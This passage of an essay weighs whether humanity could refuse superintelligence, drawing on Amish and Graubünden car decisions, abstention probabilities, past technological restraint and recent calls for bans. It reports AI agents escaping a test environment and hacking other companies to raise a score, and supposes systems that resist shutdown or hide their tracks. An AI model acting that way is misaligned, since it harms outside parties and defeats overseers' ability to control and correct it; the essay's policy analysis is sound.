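After the vote, the number of vehicles rose tenfold within six years. The canton had 136 cars at the end of 1925 and now has 126,000 for about 200,000 people, one of the highest rates in Switzerland. Once most people drive, buses run less often, shops move out of the villages and life without a car becomes harder, so people buy cars partly because others have them. Steiner notes that the growth in traffic brought jams, noise, pollution and more accidents, much as the opponents had feared. The high rate of car ownership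 shows that a majority wouldn't go back, but it doesn't show that everyone is better off or that the earlier voters were wrong.

Graubünden also lost very little by waiting. Its residents could drive the day after the vote, and the rest of Switzerland had not harmed them in the meantime. Japan needed about half a century to undo the effects of falling behind, and it had that chance because the outsiders who arrived wanted trade and concessions rather than its land. The Moriori had no such chance because the newcomers wanted the islands themselves. Changing the law after 1835 would not have helped the people the newcomers had already killed.

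## Whether the precedent carries over to superintelligence

The Moriori kept their law and still suffered from the decisions of people who had never accepted it. Superintelligence could put all of humanity in that position, because on Yudkowsky and Soares's account a single builder anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. Refusal would also be harder than giving up cars because people could learn less beforehand and would have to decide faster. But the case for refusal is stronger, since going without superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe as well as deprive people of a benefit.

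### One builder is enough

Suppose 99 of the 100 adults in an Amish district obey the ban on cars, and the last one keeps a car hidden in town. The others still live close together and need one another, so the rule keeps nearly all its value.

Suppose that 20 companies and governments could build superintelligence, and that each has a 99% chance of abstaining in any given year. If they choose independently, the chance that all 20 abstain is about 82% for one year (0.99^20) and about 13% for ten years (0.99^200). None of the 20 is reckless, since each would hold out for a century on average. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

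| Actors able to build it | Chance that each abstains in a year | Chance that nobody has built it after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 13% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | less than 0.01% |
| 20, who all keep or all break a treaty together | 99% | 90% |

The assumption that the 20 choose independently leaves out a lot, because companies and governments watch one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a game where everyone would do better if all held back, but each does worse by holding back alone. At a protest in San Francisco in November 2026, former software engineer Zack M. Davis said that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, competitors such as OpenAI or China would get dangerously far ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*.

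This rivalry makes each actor less likely to abstain, so 99% is probably too high during a race. But actors whose choices depend on one another can also hold back together. Suppose the 20 sign a treaty that has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that none of them builds superintelligence while it lasts. Each is as reliable as before, yet the chance of getting through ten years rises from 13% to 90%. The opposite kind of dependence, in which one actor builds because the others are holding back, has a much smaller effect. Even if no two actors ever built in the same year, and each still had a 1% chance of building, the chance would fall only to about 11%.

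The calculation also assumes that anyone who decides to build superintelligence succeeds. If other governments noticed and stopped nine attempts in ten, each actor's yearly chance of building it would fall to 0.1%, and the chance that nobody built it within a decade would rise to 82%. Stopping that many attempts may be feasible while the work needs huge datacentres, but the number of capable actors will grow if chips get cheaper and methods spread. A permanent refusal would also have to hold indefinitely, and with the same 20 actors and the same policing, the chance that nobody had built superintelligence after a century would be about 14%.

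### No neighbour to watch

Amish churches watch how a device affects their neighbours, and a member who tries one is supposed to give it up if the church objects. Nobody can observe the effects of superintelligence this way yet, because nobody has built one. People might also be unable to end a trial, since a system far more capable than its makers might be able to stop them from switching it off. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the line "There is no second chance" from Prince Harry, who signed a 2025 statement against superintelligence.

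People can learn something from weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to adjust, according to Axios. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter that such behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Like the Amish, people here saw a machine cause limited harm and reconsidered their plans.

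A weaker system may be a poor guide to a stronger one, however. An agent that gets caught hacking a company shows people what to look for, but a more capable one might hide its tracks. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

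Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something closer to an Amish trial. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think people could lose control of even an AI perfectly aligned with human values if it became too much more intelligent than they are.

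In an Amish district, the members decide whether a trial of a technology has gone badly, and they can tell the person using it to stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company ignored it. They want to measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore pass a threshold without perplexity revealing it.

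### Deciding about the whole category

The Amish can take decades to decide on a technology, as they have with cell phones. Even cautious proposals for AI allow much less time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* An Amish district reviews its rules every six months, so under either wait a model could help produce its successor before the next meeting.

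The historian Dixie Dillon Lane drew a lesson from this mismatch in her June 2026 essay for Front Porch Republic. She already finds it hard to use a laptop wisely, and says she can't judge every new form of AI offered as a solution to her problems, because that would mean making too many decisions with too little information. She expects most people to give up. In her comic example, a community considers hooks and eyes, then laces, then buttons. Within an hour, technology companies have invented a fastener that also regulates your blood pressure and teaches your children, so the community might do better to decide about fasteners in general.

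Lane's model is the Amish ban on owning cars. She argues that because the Amish rejected cars as a category, they could work out when a member might ride in one, and would not have to start from nothing if someone asked about a Tesla. She wants schools to decide first whether generative AI belongs in education at all, because a school that starts by trying to catch up with the technology has already accepted it. She then wants them to allow careful exceptions to whichever rule they choose.

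Judging a whole category of technology is a sensible way to cope with fast change, and it suits superintelligence better than reviewing each new model would. But by Kelly's account the Amish banned cars after noticing what drivers did on Sundays, whereas people deciding about superintelligence would have to judge it before seeing it in use.

The boundary would also be harder to draw than the Amish one between cars and buggies. Superintelligence is at the far end of a scale that starts with the chatbots people already use, and no obvious gap separates it from the systems just below it. Someone would have to choose a point on the scale, and companies would have reason to build right up to it. Lane was writing about what families and schools should use, and a school that draws its line in the wrong place can move it the following year.

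### What refusal might prevent

An Amish farmer who doesn't use a tractor in the field gives up a faster harvest but protects his ties with his neighbours. Someone who fears that superintelligence might kill everyone is trying to avoid a much greater harm, so they can give up far more than the Amish do and still think refusal worthwhile.

If a future with superintelligence scores 100 when it goes well, a future without it scores 95, and extinction scores 0, then refusing superintelligence would lose 5 points if it were as safe as a tractor. If it had a 10% chance of causing extinction, refusing it would gain 5 points on average.

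Nate Soares, as Mowshowitz quotes him, describes experts as disagreeing about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. Someone who accepts the higher estimate doesn't need the Amish as a precedent, because almost any tolerable future would be better than building superintelligence. For someone who accepts the lower estimate, the decision depends heavily on how good life without superintelligence would be. If destruction is worth 0 and a good outcome with superintelligence is worth 100, a person should refuse above a 5% risk if life without it is worth 95, and above a 40% risk if that life is worth 60.

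So the danger of superintelligence strengthens the case for refusing it, but makes the contentment of the Amish less important to that case. The danger doesn't settle whether humanity could keep to a refusal. Technologies that governments and scientists have held back in modern times are more useful evidence on that question.

### Modern cases of restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity should at least consider not building it. In his notes on the essay, the technologist Andy Matuschak highlights her complaint that people in AI cheerfully set out to create something like a god, yet dismiss slowing down because coordinating people seems hard.

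Grace answered with a list of technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including biological weapons, human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans. She acknowledged that some of the weapons may not have been useful. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds radiological weapons and genetically modified crops in Europe.

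The group then looked for cases that would fit a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. This excludes a company that drops a product because it might get sued. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the first case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

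Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, resembles superintelligence in one respect, because a single large country could probably do it for the whole planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. No country has deployed it on a large scale, but most of that value lies in the future and would be spread over many countries, so no government has given up a gain close to that size. A country that started would also have to continue for years to change the climate much, which would give others time to object.

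Nearly every government has accepted a ban on biological weapons. But the 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme went on for about two decades and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty was still worth having, because most countries didn't build biological weapons and nobody fought a war with the Soviet ones. If a treaty banned superintelligence, one violation on that scale might be enough to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

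Scientists have also mostly refrained from editing human embryos to produce children with altered genes. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint survived because his breach directly affected only a few children. It also relied on the disapproval of other scientists, which would do less to stop a government that wanted an edited population.

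Both cases resemble the Amish district with one hidden car, in that people broke the rule but it kept most of its value. They are good evidence that valuable technologies don't always spread as soon as they become possible, but they give little reason to expect a rule to last without any breaches.

The historical record may contain better cases. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has listed about 160 technologies that people may have delayed, held back or abandoned, though he warns that many of these cases need much more investigation. Even a long list could mislead, since nobody knows how many tempting technologies people did build in the same period.

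### The argument that bans only delay

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think restraint of this kind cannot work on AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover technologies in an order they do not choose. They cite cases in which different people arrived at the same inventions and institutions. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed papers for an almost identical design. In 1886, two men on different continents discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, cities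 laid out on grids and hereditary nobles.

They then explain away the apparent successes of restraint. Governments could hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, they expect every attempt to give it up to fail. They cite Britain's early 19th-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

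Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that civilizations have more choice than this argument allows. His example is the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although people could have pushed the carts. He calls the argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology nobody built offered no decisive advantage. He also notes that Mechanize is recruiting engineers, which would be unnecessary if the outcome were certain. He thinks the founders want talented people to believe that automation is inevitable so that they will help bring it about.

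Drago is right about the sweeping version of the argument, but the narrower version makes a prediction that a single case could refute. That case would be a technology that offered its builders a quick and overwhelming advantage and that all of them gave up. Biological weapons don't qualify, because they are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side. Gene-edited children don't offer a quick advantage, because they take 20 years to grow up. Tokugawa Japan let its guns stagnate when no rival was threatening to invade. So the best-known cases of restraint fit the Mechanize argument about as well as they fit Grace's.

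But the prediction applies only to a technology that benefits the people who build it. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would give them no advantage, and Barnett and colleagues do not discuss that possibility. According to Bill Joy, the United States gave up biological weapons because it expected them to increase the threats it faced. If leaders of countries able to build superintelligence expected the same of it, they would have a selfish reason to abstain, and a treaty would require much less of them. But they might not expect this, and a leader who thinks the danger is 5% and the prize is world dominance may take the gamble.

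Substitutes could also make superintelligence easier to give up. Drago's main example of steering technology is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years until it could compete with coal. If governments did the same for AI tools that work alongside people, they might remove much of the temptation to build superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues answer that such tools will always lose to full automation, because a vacuum cleaner needs somebody in the room while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms by themselves. This argument is strong for cleaning rooms but applies less clearly to a goal such as curing cancer, where one good result is enough and it matters less how many people helped.

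Even if the Mechanize founders are right that bans only delay a technology, their argument counts against refusing superintelligence permanently, not against delaying it. Ten more years of safety research could be very valuable, and most people who now call for restraint are asking for more time.

### Calls for restraint since 2025

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 signatures.

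The signatories are therefore asking for a prohibition that could end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The two conditions could take a very long time to meet, because experts are far from a consensus, with estimates of the danger ranging from 2% to 90%.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Hardin quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the poll seems to show only that 5% support the current unregulated development of AI, and a person could want regulation without opposing a race.

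Employees of the AI companies asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 28, 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They want to be able to slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

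The signers disagreed about how far a slowdown might need to go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development." A colleague who goes by viemccoy signed the same letter but promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever," because he wants AI to eliminate death and disease. Soares thought the wording was far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

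Since then the companies have gone further without proposing to stop. Anthropic said in November that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI made the strongest statement from any developer in an essay the same day, saying "We would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The promise is conditional, and OpenAI is still building. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters at a summit in Barbados that he wanted talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, "not to stop innovation," according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

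Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In November, about a hundred protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco demanded a treaty between the United States and China, and the organisers announced rallies in some 20 cities. Their model was the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty let five countries keep the weapons they already had, so it is a poor model for preventing a danger that a single builder could cause.

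Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill Sanders presented in September would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Congress could later repeal the ban, and an American law by itself could not stop a builder in China. Sanders wants a permanent ban because of the danger. In a Senate speech on December 2, he called AI a national emergency and an unprecedented threat to the economy, society and the future of humanity, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

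A few signers of the 2025 statement come closer to saying that humanity would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both called it "completely unnecessary." But Moore also wants people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly to cure diseases, and Harari expects controllable tools to deliver AI's benefits more reliably. They think superintelligence is unnecessary because other machines could do the work, whereas Berry and McKibben doubt that people need machines to do the work at all. In these calls, no one argues that humanity should give up superintelligence forever because people already have enough.
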